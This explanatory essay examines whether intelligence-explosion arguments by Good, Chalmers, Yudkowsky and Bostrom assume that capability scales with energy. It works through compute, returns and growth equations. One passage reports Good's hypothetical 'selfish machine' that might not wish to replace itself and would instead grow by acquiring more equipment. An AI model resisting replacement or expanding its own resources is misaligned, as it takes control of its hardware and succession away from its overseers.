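# Do intelligence explosion scenarios assume something about how capability scales with energy?

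## What is an intelligence explosion, and how does energy become capability?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve their successors, causing machine capability to grow rapidly. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. Researchers now call the underlying loop recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the loop, uses the term even for cases where humans still do almost all of the work or the gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition, self-improvement has already begun on a small scale, though well short of an explosion, since AI systems have helped find faster methods of multiplying matrices, the main operation in training AI.

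An intelligence explosion would produce what is usually called a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human one. "Singularity" is a looser word. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings, including accelerating technological change, a horizon beyond which prediction fails, and infinite progress in a finite time, though few if any people thought the last was plausible. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), sorted the discussion into three schools and pointed out that their strong claims conflict. If technology follows smooth curves that forecasters can extend to 2099, then superhuman minds have neither made the future unpredictable nor sped up progress beyond those curves.

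Yudkowsky's third school is the intelligence explosion proper. In its strong form, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence rises far beyond human ability before reaching physical limits. This version therefore includes a physical upper limit but does not specify how much energy the ascent would take.

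### From watts to effective compute

Power, P, is energy used per second, measured in watts, and one watt is one joule per second. A chip turns each joule into some number of arithmetic operations, and that number is its hardware efficiency, η. Multiplying the two gives operations per second. Software then decides how much useful work comes out of each operation. If a new training method reaches the same result with half the arithmetic, software efficiency, S, has doubled relative to the old method. The product of all three is effective compute:

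effective compute per second = S × η × P

For example, a computing cluster whose chips draw 100 megawatts (10^8 watts) and perform 10^12 operations per joule carries out 10^20 operations per second. If S is 1 for today's software, effective compute is also 10^20 per second. Doubling η, S or the power would double this to 2 × 10^20, but only doubling the power would double the electricity bill.

The numbers are realistic. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, puts Nvidia's widely used H100 chip at up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule in a common 16-bit number format. That is a peak rate, and it counts only the chip's own power. Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, a running collection of findings, attributes only about 40% of an AI data center's power to the main processors. A 100-megawatt site running H100s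 could therefore perform at most about 5.6 × 10^19 operations per second.

The growth of the largest data centers also reflects gains in hardware efficiency. According to Epoch AI, the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Power therefore grew about 2.3-fold a year and computing about 3.3-fold. The ratio of computing to power rose roughly 40% a year, which matches the yearly improvement in the efficiency of leading chips.

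Software efficiency is harder to pin down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that puts the improvement at roughly two to six times a year, a wide range that reflects how uncertain the figure is. The border between S and η is also blurry. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, combines them into one quantity, useful model operations per joule, and then divides it into four parts: the chips, the number formats, the design of the model, and the engineering that keeps the chips busy. A switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could count as better hardware or better software. The choice doesn't affect effective compute, because S and η are multiplied together, as long as the same gain isn't counted in both.

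### The unknown step from compute to capability

Capability is how well a system performs intellectual tasks. Some function turns effective compute into capability, and the usual placeholder for it is g:

capability = g(effective compute)

Nobody knows the general form of g, partly because capability has no agreed unit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives chess as an example. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating scale, but exponentially in their odds of winning against a fixed opponent, a more basic measure of playing strength. Both descriptions are correct, because Elo is the logarithm of those odds. There is also a deeper disagreement about what intelligence is. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as the ability to learn efficiently, or capability per unit of input. On that definition, efficiency is already part of the quantity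 on the left-hand side of the equation.

Measurements of "intelligence per joule" have this problem. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested language models small enough to run on personal machines on about a million questions, recording accuracy and energy for each. Accuracy per joule rose 18-fold from the best pairing of model and chip in 2023 to the best in 2025. The study attributes a factor of 5.9 to hardware and 3.1 to the models. The models' factor doesn't measure S directly, because it is the ratio of two success rates, 71.3% and 23.2%. Since a success rate cannot pass 100%, even perfect models could raise this factor only another 1.4-fold on the same test. The hardware factor depends on the denominator, and falls to 1.7 when accuracy is measured per watt instead of per joule, because newer chips also finish sooner and a measure of power ignores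 the time saved. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) proposes a more formal ratio, relating the thermodynamic energy requirements of computing to a general measure of task performance, but any such ratio still depends on the scale chosen to measure intelligence.

Doubling effective compute might also allow either twice as many copies of an existing system or a larger and better one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to growth models that treat the two as interchangeable. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds that implausible and models two quantities separately: the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and the output per unit of compute on those tasks. If only the second improves,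 the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. If only the first improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks, with less compute for each. A rise in S therefore doesn't guarantee a comparable rise in capability, and a model that tracks efficiency alone describes what *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls an "efficiency explosion".

### Energy for training and energy for running

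AI systems use energy mainly for training and inference. Training, in which a model learns from data, happens once per model, and the energy it takes is power multiplied by time. Inference, which means running the finished model, takes energy for as long as anyone uses it.

Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that a recent frontier training run took around 10^26 operations. The example cluster would finish one in a million seconds, or about twelve days, using 10^14 joules. A cluster with half the power would take twice as long and use the same energy. Developers have used longer runs to limit the power they need. Epoch AI, in a forecast written with the electricity research institute EPRI, found that training runs had been lengthening by 26% to 50% a year. Ostrovsky compares the energy used in the final training run of xAI's Grok 4 to a year's electricity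 for a town of 4,000 Americans.

A single chatbot reply takes about 10^14 operations, a trillion times fewer. At 10^12 operations per joule, the arithmetic alone would use 100 joules, or 0.03 watt-hours. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply from a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours, but that figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, and real chips run below their peak rate. At the idealized rate, the example cluster could produce a million replies per second.

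An intelligence explosion would need energy to run the copies of the current system that do the research and, usually, to train the successor they design. It would also need energy for experiments, which use many times as much compute as the final training run, according to Ostrovsky. Epoch AI's forecast describes the industry's AI power as split roughly equally among training, experiments and inference. An intelligence explosion could therefore stall for lack of compute to test ideas, even with ample power for the automated researchers. Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs the researchers, not the compute for experiments or training.

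### Returns and growth

Economists use "returns" to describe how much extra output comes from an extra unit of input. Suppose a system with one unit of effective compute scores 10 on a capability scale. Under linear returns, two units give 20 and four give 40. Under diminishing returns, the score still rises, but by less. If capability is proportional to the square root of compute, for example, two units give about 14 and four give 20. Under increasing returns, the score rises by a larger proportion than compute does, for example to 28 with two units and 80 with four.

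Growth, by contrast, describes change over time. Its main patterns are easiest to tell apart by how long each successive doubling takes.

| Pattern of growth | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Time to reach 16 times the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 year | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 15 years |
| Exponential | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 4 years |
| Hyperbolic | 1 year | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | just under 2 years |

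In the hyperbolic row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. This is a mathematical singularity, a finite date at which the equation reaches infinity. People who use such equations expect them to fail before that date. Shrinking doubling times do not always produce a singularity. If the doublings took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time would grow without limit, so there would be no such date, although growth would still eventually exceed any exponential.

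Diminishing returns alone do not rule out fast growth. If capability follows the square root of effective compute and effective compute quadruples every year, capability doubles every year. An intelligence explosion depends on what makes effective compute grow, and on whether greater capability speeds up that growth. Growth models represent this feedback with an equation, and some of them hold the power supply constant.

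### Three readings of "capability scales with energy"

The phrase can mean at least three things, and a scenario may need one of them without the others.

- (a) More power buys proportionally more capability. With S and η held fixed, 200 megawatts would give twice the capability of 100.
- (b) Capability per joule can keep rising, through better chips, better software or both.
- (c) The energy supply can keep growing, so that P itself goes up.

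Reading (a) is a strong claim about the shape of g. It requires a scale on which "twice the capability" means something, and linear returns on that scale. Few scenarios need an assumption this exact. Under the square-root rule, (a) is false, but capability still rises as long as effective compute does.

A software intelligence explosion, which Tadepalli defines as self-sustaining acceleration with compute and human labor both fixed, depends only on the software half of (b). Ten doublings of S would multiply the example cluster's effective compute by 1,024 while its power draw stayed at 100 megawatts. Getting the same increase from power alone would take about 102 gigawatts, more than three times the roughly 30 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates for all the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. A scenario in which AI systems also design chips could rely on gains in η as well, but only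 up to a point, because erasing a bit of information requires a minimum amount of energy (the Landauer limit). A scenario in which they build power plants and factories relies on (c).

In (b) and (c), "keep" means for long enough to carry capability well past the human level. No scenario requires chips to improve or power stations to multiply forever. Equations that end in a singularity can describe that period accurately even though they break down later.

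The further reading (a) is from true, the more the other two readings matter. Lu argues this from scaling laws, the measured relations between training compute and a model's error in predicting text. In these laws, error falls as a small power of compute. With the exponent Lu uses for illustration, 0.063, halving the reducible part of the error takes about 60,000 times as much compute. If efficiency and run length stayed the same, a 100-megawatt training run would need 6 terawatts, 200 times the power capacity of every AI data center in the world at the end of 2025. At constant power, the same step would take about sixteen doublings of η × S.

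## What did I. J. Good's argument assume?

I. J. Good made the argument in a 1958 lecture, a 1962 essay and a long 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which is the version later writers usually quote. In the article, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He concluded that once such a machine existed, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

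The passage takes up a few lines of an article that is mostly about memory and meaning in the brain. With the missing step added, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. By definition, this machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
3. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
4. So the machine can design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
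5. **(Unstated)** Each new machine can do the same in turn, with gains that do not shrink too fast.
6. So machine intelligence will rise far above the human level.

Step 4 relies on people having designed the first machine. If that machine can improve on people's best designs, it can improve on its own design, provided that a better one exists. Similar reasoning applies to the next machine, if a more intelligent machine is always a better designer. But the reasoning doesn't show how large each improvement would be, so a thousand improvements could add up to very little.

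### Size, speed, cost and value

Good's writings give many figures for the machine, nearly all about equipment and money. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) supposed that a good enough machine might cost $100 million. Its owners could then set it to work on a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He suspected that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to a great many. He also expected that within ten years electronic components would be small, cheap and perhaps a million times as fast as neurons.

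In 1965 Good estimated that the human cortex has about five billion neurons, with far more of them working at once than the components of any computer of the time. He therefore thought the machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel", perhaps with tiny radio transmitters linking its artificial neurons. At ten dollars per neuron, simulating a whole brain would cost about $100 billion. Starting from an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, Good suggested that the machine would be worth a "megakeynes", or £10^17, though he was unsure whether the value would be positive or negative. A positive value that large would justify almost any electricity bill, although Good did not draw this conclusion.

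Good also made a guess about returns to spending. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that one costing twice as much would be ultraintelligent. If so, returns to spending rise steeply just above the human level. If the machine's power use doubled along with its cost, capability would rise by much more than power, a stronger relation than the proportional one in reading (a). But Good gave no evidence for his guess, and it covers only the first such machine, not whether its successors would bring similar returns.

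Good also saw that better design could replace hardware. He suggested that a well-designed machine with 10^9 components might be as intelligent as a much more carelessly designed one with 10^13. In the effective compute equation, the better design has 10,000 times the software efficiency, if the components work at the same rate. The energy saving could be just as large. If every component drew one milliwatt, for example, the well-designed machine would need one megawatt and the careless one ten gigawatts. Good made no such calculation. He objected to designs in which only a small proportion of the components were active at any one time, because he thought idle equipment was wasteful. That objection makes sense if components are expensive, but not if electricity is the scarce input and idle components draw no current.

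The 1965 article barely mentions the machine's energy use. In the introduction, Good said he would not discuss transistors, diodes or cryogenics (here, electronics that work at very low temperatures). He added in brackets that cryogenics had the merit of "low power consumption", which would be valuable in an ultraintelligent machine. He evidently knew that the machine's power use would matter, but he gave no figure for it and did not return to it when he discussed the explosion. Elsewhere, the article uses the word "energy" only when discussing circuits for retrieving documents and the activity of the dreaming brain. The 1959 lecture and the 1962 essay do not mention the machine's energy use.

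### Improvement by becoming larger

Good came closest to an assumption about resources in his 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He began with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. According to Good, reaching the level of a human baby would take many times the expense, but going from there to the baby Newton would take only a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design "a far more economical and larger machine". An "explosive" development in science would follow, by which he meant one far faster than any before, not one in which anything became infinite.

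A more "economical" machine could use less power, while a "larger" one could use more. A machine with ten times as many components would need ten times the power if each component drew as much as before, but the same power if each drew a tenth as much. Good probably used "economical" to refer to money, and he gave no figures to show which effect was bigger.

He then considered a selfish machine that might not wish to replace itself with a better one. Good answered that people could let it improve itself instead, for example "by becoming larger". In 1965 he gave a similar answer, with the machine "acquiring new equipment". Such a machine gains intelligence by adding hardware, without needing a better design. Unless the new parts are more efficient than the old, its power use rises with its size. This kind of self-improvement can go far only if extra hardware keeps adding intelligence and someone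 keeps supplying the energy to run it.

Good did consider other kinds of limits to growth. He wrote in a note that a brain with too many neurons might face insurmountable problems of organization, just as businesses and countries can be too large. That might explain why people are not much more intelligent than they are, though he found other explanations more acceptable, such as that a bigger head would make a person top-heavy. He also allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope for explosive progress would lie with specially bred humans, but he thought it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. This is the closest he came to defending the unstated step, and he did so only by guessing at the odds. Even without a ceiling, the gains could become too small or require too many resources to matter.

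### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers later made the unstated step central to the argument. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) distinguishes three levels: "AI", which is at least human level; "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human; and "AI++", which exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. Chalmers used Good's reasoning to get from AI+ to AI++. The first AI+ creates a significantly more intelligent system, that system does the same, and enough such steps end in superintelligence. The conclusion holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their capacity to create others, such as a war or a decision to stop.

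The sequence depends on increases in intelligence bringing proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called a proportionality thesis. His formal version also allows more than proportionate increases. Suppose that people have an intelligence of 1 and that the best system they can design has 1.1. This system is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so under the thesis its own best design must be at least 10% more intelligent than theirs, which is at least 1.1 × 1.1, or 1.21. The same reasoning gives at least 1.33 for the next system, and so on. The 10% improvement achieved by the human designers is therefore the minimum for every later generation.

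Chalmers suggested that denying this thesis was perhaps the most promising way to resist the argument. Most of the other steps from AI+ to AI++ are true by definition or follow by arithmetic, so the thesis is the main factual claim in this part of the argument. He listed three ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, returns might diminish, or more intelligent systems might not be better designers. Good defined the first machine as better than people at design, which rules out the last possibility for that machine, but his definition doesn't specify how much better the machine's successors would be.

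Chalmers defended the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He argued that a relatively small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average human would design nothing important. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one point on the scale, and Turing also drew on training, colleagues and earlier inventions. We can't tell from it whether returns stay high many generations later. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have also given reasons to expect that they will, while David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls such growth assumptions scientifically implausible.

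In his second article, *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that none of the commentators had focused on the proportionality thesis, since the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had come close, objecting that a series of ever-smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions already required every system in the sequence to be more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. That deals with the formal objection, but Chalmers accepted that the required successor may be impossible to design.

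Chalmers also reported a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" better than any existing teacher could train still better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone expects this to happen. Chalmers thought the parody fails because a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and because the capacity of the human brain may bring diminishing returns. He thought a defender of Good could argue that AI design is different. That defense would need facts about design, because the two arguments have the same form.

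### How fast can the gains shrink?

Chalmers illustrated diminishing returns with gains of 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. The table compares this pattern with three others, all starting from a level of 1.

| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | After 50 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | 2.6 | 117 | none |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, ... | 1.21 | 1.21 | about 1.21 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, ... (10% divided by the generation number) | 1.33 | 1.56 | none |
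| 100%, 90%, 81%, 73%, ... | 141 | about 3,300 | about 3,500 |

If each generation is 10% better than the last, the level passes 100 times the start in the 49th generation and keeps growing. If the gain starts at 10% but halves each generation, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. Every machine in this second series is still better than the one that designed it, so machines can design better machines without causing an explosion.

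The level grows without limit if the percentage gains add up to infinity. The gains in the third row meet this condition, but they add up so slowly that the level takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10^19 to reach 100. In the last row, the gains shrink by a tenth each time and add up to a finite total, which limits the level, yet it passes 100 in only nine generations. Unlimited growth is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an intelligence explosion. The gains have to last long enough to take the machines far beyond human level within a reasonable number of generations. Chalmers likewise noted that the thesis need hold only for certain kinds of system and a limited number of steps.

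The percentages also depend on the scale. Chalmers conceded that an argument that works on one measure of intelligence will almost certainly fail on another, such as its logarithm. If each machine scores 10% higher than the last on the original scale, its score rises by a fixed amount on a logarithmic one, so the same machines show gains of 100%, 50%, 33% and so on, counting from the first improved machine. He therefore restricted the argument to measures that fit ordinary judgments of intelligence, but such judgments may give little guidance on what counts as 10% more intelligent than a machine already far beyond any human.

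### What if each gain also needs more power?

The proportionality thesis relates the intelligence of a designer to the intelligence of its best design, and has no term for the power that either uses. Suppose the first machine draws 100 megawatts and each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, as the thesis allows. If better software provides all of the gains, the first machine to pass 100 times the starting level still draws 100 megawatts. If each 10% gain needs 10% more power, that machine draws about 10.7 gigawatts, roughly a third of the power capacity of the world's AI data centers at the end of 2025. If capability grows with the square root of power, each gain needs 21% more power, and the machine draws 1.1 terawatts. In that last case, a supply of 30 gigawatts would stop the process after 29 generations, at about 16 times the starting level.

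The thesis could be true in all three cases. A shortage of power might also slow the process without stopping it. Suppose each design project needs 21% more energy than the last, while the power supply stays fixed and efficiency doesn't improve. Each project then takes 21% longer. If the first takes a year, the 49th takes more than 9,000 years, although every generation still gains 10%. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that a singularity requires both unlimited total gains and generation times that add up to a finite total. The thesis covers only the gains. To argue that the process would also be quick, Chalmers added the premise that AI+ systems would run on hardware much faster than the human brain.

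Neither author specified which of these cases he had in mind. Good allowed machines to become larger and valued low power consumption, but he never connected power with the size of the gains. Chalmers wrote that if energy is finite, the process cannot continue indefinitely, though it might still reach the limits of what is physically possible. He also observed that most feedback loops in nature lose momentum because resources such as energy are limited, and accepted that the same could happen here. But he thought foreseeable energy supplies would probably be enough for many generations of AI+, which would also be likely to find new ways to exploit energy. He didn't estimate how much power each generation would need, so the reader can't check how many generations the supply would cover.

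Chalmers treated a shortage of resources as a defeater, separate from the proportionality thesis, but admitted in a footnote that the line between the two is blurry. One could say that a system without enough power has the capacity to design its successor but can't use it, or that it never had the capacity, in which case the shortage makes the thesis false. Chalmers thought the choice would not matter much for his purposes, but it affects what his argument assumes about energy. On the first description, the argument assumes nothing about energy, but an explosion follows only if there is enough of it. On the second, the thesis requires enough power for every generation it covers.

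Energy matters more directly to Chalmers's fallback position, which is that even if intelligence hits diminishing returns, greater speed and larger numbers could produce something close to superintelligence. He imagined a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, or about 160 million seconds. Suppose that 200 AI systems could do the same work in five years on one kilowatt each, again a figure chosen for illustration. At the same efficiency, doing that work in one second would take the same total energy but 160 million times the power, or about 32 terawatts. That is roughly a thousand times the power capacity of all the AI data centers at the end of 2025.

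## What reasons are given for expecting sustained returns to intelligence?

Good and Chalmers both assumed, largely without argument, that the gains from one generation of machines to the next would stay large for a long time. Two later writers tried to justify this assumption. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), looked for reasons mainly in human evolution. Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argued that machines might well become easier to improve at around the human level. Neither framed the argument in terms of power use, but Yudkowsky's evidence concerns the brain, which uses a lot of energy, so it bears directly on how capability scales with energy.

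### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI system can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms. These let it think more or better, and it can use the extra thinking in the same way. The return is how much new thinking each round produces.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started up in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. A reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. With the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second if a few of the neutrons had not emerged late. The speed of growth therefore depends on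 the time per round as well as the return, and for AI that time is the generation time.

The case for a k below 1 is that many computing tasks need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. If a million units of work bring a return equal to their natural logarithm, the return is 13.8 units. Reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the return by only about 0.00001, and the process fizzles out. Yudkowsky thought k would be well above 1, mainly because human evolution doesn't look like a fizzle.

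### Why did the human brain grow?

An animal has a limited supply of chemical energy to divide among its organs. Yudkowsky argued that in a species near evolutionary equilibrium, one more unit of energy should help survival and reproduction about as much if the brain used it as if the immune system did. Otherwise natural selection would shift energy from one to the other.

Yudkowsky concluded from hominid evolution that better brain algorithms had raised the return on giving the brain more energy. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation let it do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking were worth little, the brain would shrink and the saved energy would go to other organs. Hominid brains grew instead, and human brains are now about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient,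 for example, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more on lighting in total.

This is weaker evidence about capability per watt than it might seem. In a simple model, a brain's net benefit is its capability minus a penalty proportional to its power, P, and better algorithms quadruple software efficiency, S.

- If capability follows the square root of S × P, the most beneficial power level also quadruples, roughly matching the growth in brain size. Capability quadruples too, so capability per watt ends up exactly where it began.
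- If capability follows the logarithm of S × P, the best power level doesn't change, and the brain stays the same size.
- If capability is proportional to S × P, as in reading (a), there is no best level. Once a larger brain pays at all, it keeps paying until something else stops it, such as the width of the birth canal.

The growth of the brain is therefore evidence against logarithmic returns, but it is consistent with returns that diminish as strongly as a square root. Even the evidence against logarithmic returns is weak, because brains could have grown under them if competition between hominids made intelligence more valuable or if food became easier to get.

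Yudkowsky admitted that the argument gives almost no numbers. It combines two returns, how much larger brains improved thinking and how much better thinking increased the number of offspring, and the fossil record doesn't separate them. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and childhood nutrition could explain part of that. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He also thought most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees was "almost certainly" algorithmic.

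Yudkowsky's firmest conclusion was that the rise of human intelligence did not require exponential increases in computing power, which is a fair reading of the evidence. This supports the software half of reading (b) more than reading (a), and it covers only two doublings of brain size. Yudkowsky did think that adding hardware alone might push an AI system's k from below 1 to above it, as adding uranium did in Chicago, in which case the available power could determine whether an explosion began. He saw little way to estimate the chance of this.

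### Did later improvements become harder?

If each gain in intelligence were much harder to reach than the one before, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the early ones. By Yudkowsky's rough dates, evolution took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and 1.8 million to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans. He conceded that named fossils don't mark equal steps in intelligence, and that natural selection may have favored intelligence more strongly over time, which would hide diminishing returns.

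Yudkowsky's answer to the second problem uses a standard result from genetics. If a mutation raises its carriers' average number of offspring by a fraction s, its chance of spreading through the whole population is about 2s, and spreading takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations, where N is the population size. In a population of 10,000, an advantage of 1% gives a 2% chance and takes about 1,800 generations. An advantage of 0.01% gives a 0.02% chance and takes about 184,000 generations, and only a few hundred thousand separate humans from chimpanzees. The mutations that built the human brain must therefore have kept bringing noticeable benefits. But the formula measures those benefits in offspring. As Yudkowsky acknowledged, if hominids preferred mates who were even slightly cleverer, small gains in thinking could have brought large gains in offspring.

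Yudkowsky then "folded in" the curve by considering an AI system that works on its own design. Natural selection did not get better at improving brains as the brains improved, whereas such a system would apply more skill as it improved. So if natural selection produced steady gains, the AI system should produce accelerating ones. This inference is reasonable if AI designs improve about as readily as brains did. Yudkowsky expected them to improve more readily, because engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead. Freely rotating wheels, for example, are efficient but almost absent from biology, since half-finished versions are of no use.

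A critic could answer that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees may come from crossing a threshold that can be crossed only once, when language and writing let people accumulate knowledge. Yudkowsky accepted that such thresholds exist but doubted that they are all in the past, since people still can't copy skills directly from one brain to another or rewrite their own mental algorithms. This is a good reason not to assume that returns stop at the human level, but it doesn't show how many large gains remain or how much hardware and energy they would require.

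### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom put the problem in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here means design effort weighted by quality, not physical power measured in watts. Recalcitrance is a system's resistance to improvement, or the effort needed to add one unit of intelligence. Benthall (2017) pointed out in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that Bostrom gave no units for any of the three quantities.

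The feedback becomes strong after the "crossover", the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, a post for an online reading group on the book, shows how far most useful tools are from that point. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working time on web searches, making search 10% faster saves them only 0.05% of their time, so the company makes its next improvement barely sooner.

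Bostrom gave several reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, might be low near the human level. Developers might be missing a single insight, and finding it could take a system far past people at once. A system with human-level understanding could quickly read everything people have written. Enough computers might also already exist to run vast numbers of copies of the system (a "hardware overhang"). One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that such overhangs are one-off gains, and that developers would probably have used them up before reaching the human level. The objection has held up for reading, since developers already train language models on much of the internet.

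The size of any hardware overhang depends on how much power the first system needs. Bostrom noted that a program running on a personal computer could grow by a factor of thousands for about a million dollars, while one running on a supercomputer would be far more expensive to expand. Energy needs differ in the same way. A thousand computers drawing 200 watts each would need 200 kilowatts, but a system that starts at 100 megawatts would need 100 gigawatts to expand a thousandfold, far more than all the world's AI data centers could draw at the end of 2025.

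Bostrom's worked example goes further and supposes that recalcitrance keeps falling. Before the crossover, people apply a constant effort, c, and the system's intelligence, I, doubles every 18 months. For constant effort to produce such growth, recalcitrance must equal 1/I, so a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one more unit. The growth rate is then c × I. Now let the system contribute effort equal to its own intelligence. The equation becomes:

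dI/dt = (c + I) × I

At the crossover, I equals c and the total effort has doubled. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, and the next three doublings take about 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months. It passes a thousand times its crossover level just before 18 months after the crossover, and reaches infinity at 18 months. Bostrom offered this as an illustration and expected it to fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

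The example's result comes mostly from the falling recalcitrance. The table varies only how recalcitrance depends on intelligence and keeps the rest of the example the same, including the growth rate at the crossover.

| Recalcitrance after the crossover | First doubling | Time to 1,000 times the crossover level |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I (Bostrom's example) | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| Stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
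| Rises as the square root of I | 12.7 months | about 130 years |
| Rises in proportion to I | 15.4 months | about 2,100 years |

The first doublings differ by only a few months, so early progress would be a poor guide to which row applies. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall showed that growth becomes linear in the last case. The paper wrongly states that Bostrom never mentioned rising recalcitrance. In his book, Bostrom says that the easiest improvements often come first, but he argues that growing effort could outweigh a moderate rise in recalcitrance.

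Benthall also tried to show that recalcitrance must rise, using prediction as an example. A system that predicts by updating probabilities can improve its accuracy, its speed or its data. Its accuracy can't exceed that of a perfect calculation, its speed can't exceed what the hardware allows, and getting better data requires contact with the outside world. These limits are real, and the limit on speed implies that a system with fixed chips and fixed power can't improve forever. But Benthall doesn't estimate how far present systems are from the limits, so the argument doesn't rule out a large improvement before systems reach them.

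### Does the historical trend support falling recalcitrance?

Bostrom wrote that doubling every 18 months would roughly match Moore's law, the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years, once software progress is included. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that Bostrom misread this history in two ways. First, the effort was not constant, because the research needed to double hardware capacity rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Second, doubling hardware capacity does not amount to doubling intelligence. He concludes that history shows recalcitrance rising.

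The eighteen-fold figure is weaker evidence against Bostrom's argument than it appears, because it measures the effort needed for each doubling, while his recalcitrance is the effort needed for each added unit. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period, so a doubling at the end added about three million times as many transistors as one at the start, for 18 times the effort. Recalcitrance, measured as effort per added transistor, therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000, almost as fast as Bostrom supposed. With this slightly slower fall, his equation puts the singularity about 23 months after the crossover instead of 18.

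Thorstad's conclusion depends on his other point, that each doubling of transistors adds only a fixed amount of intelligence. If so, each unit of intelligence took 18 times as much effort by the end, and recalcitrance rose. On the other scale, recalcitrance fell over the same period. Since Bostrom never specified a scale, Thorstad is right that Moore's law doesn't support the example, but it doesn't refute it either.

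### Do harder ideas stop the process?

Thorstad gave five general reasons to doubt that growth could be fast and sustained, one of which is that good ideas become harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. For every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, US regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. He added that replacing human researchers with machines would not help much, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

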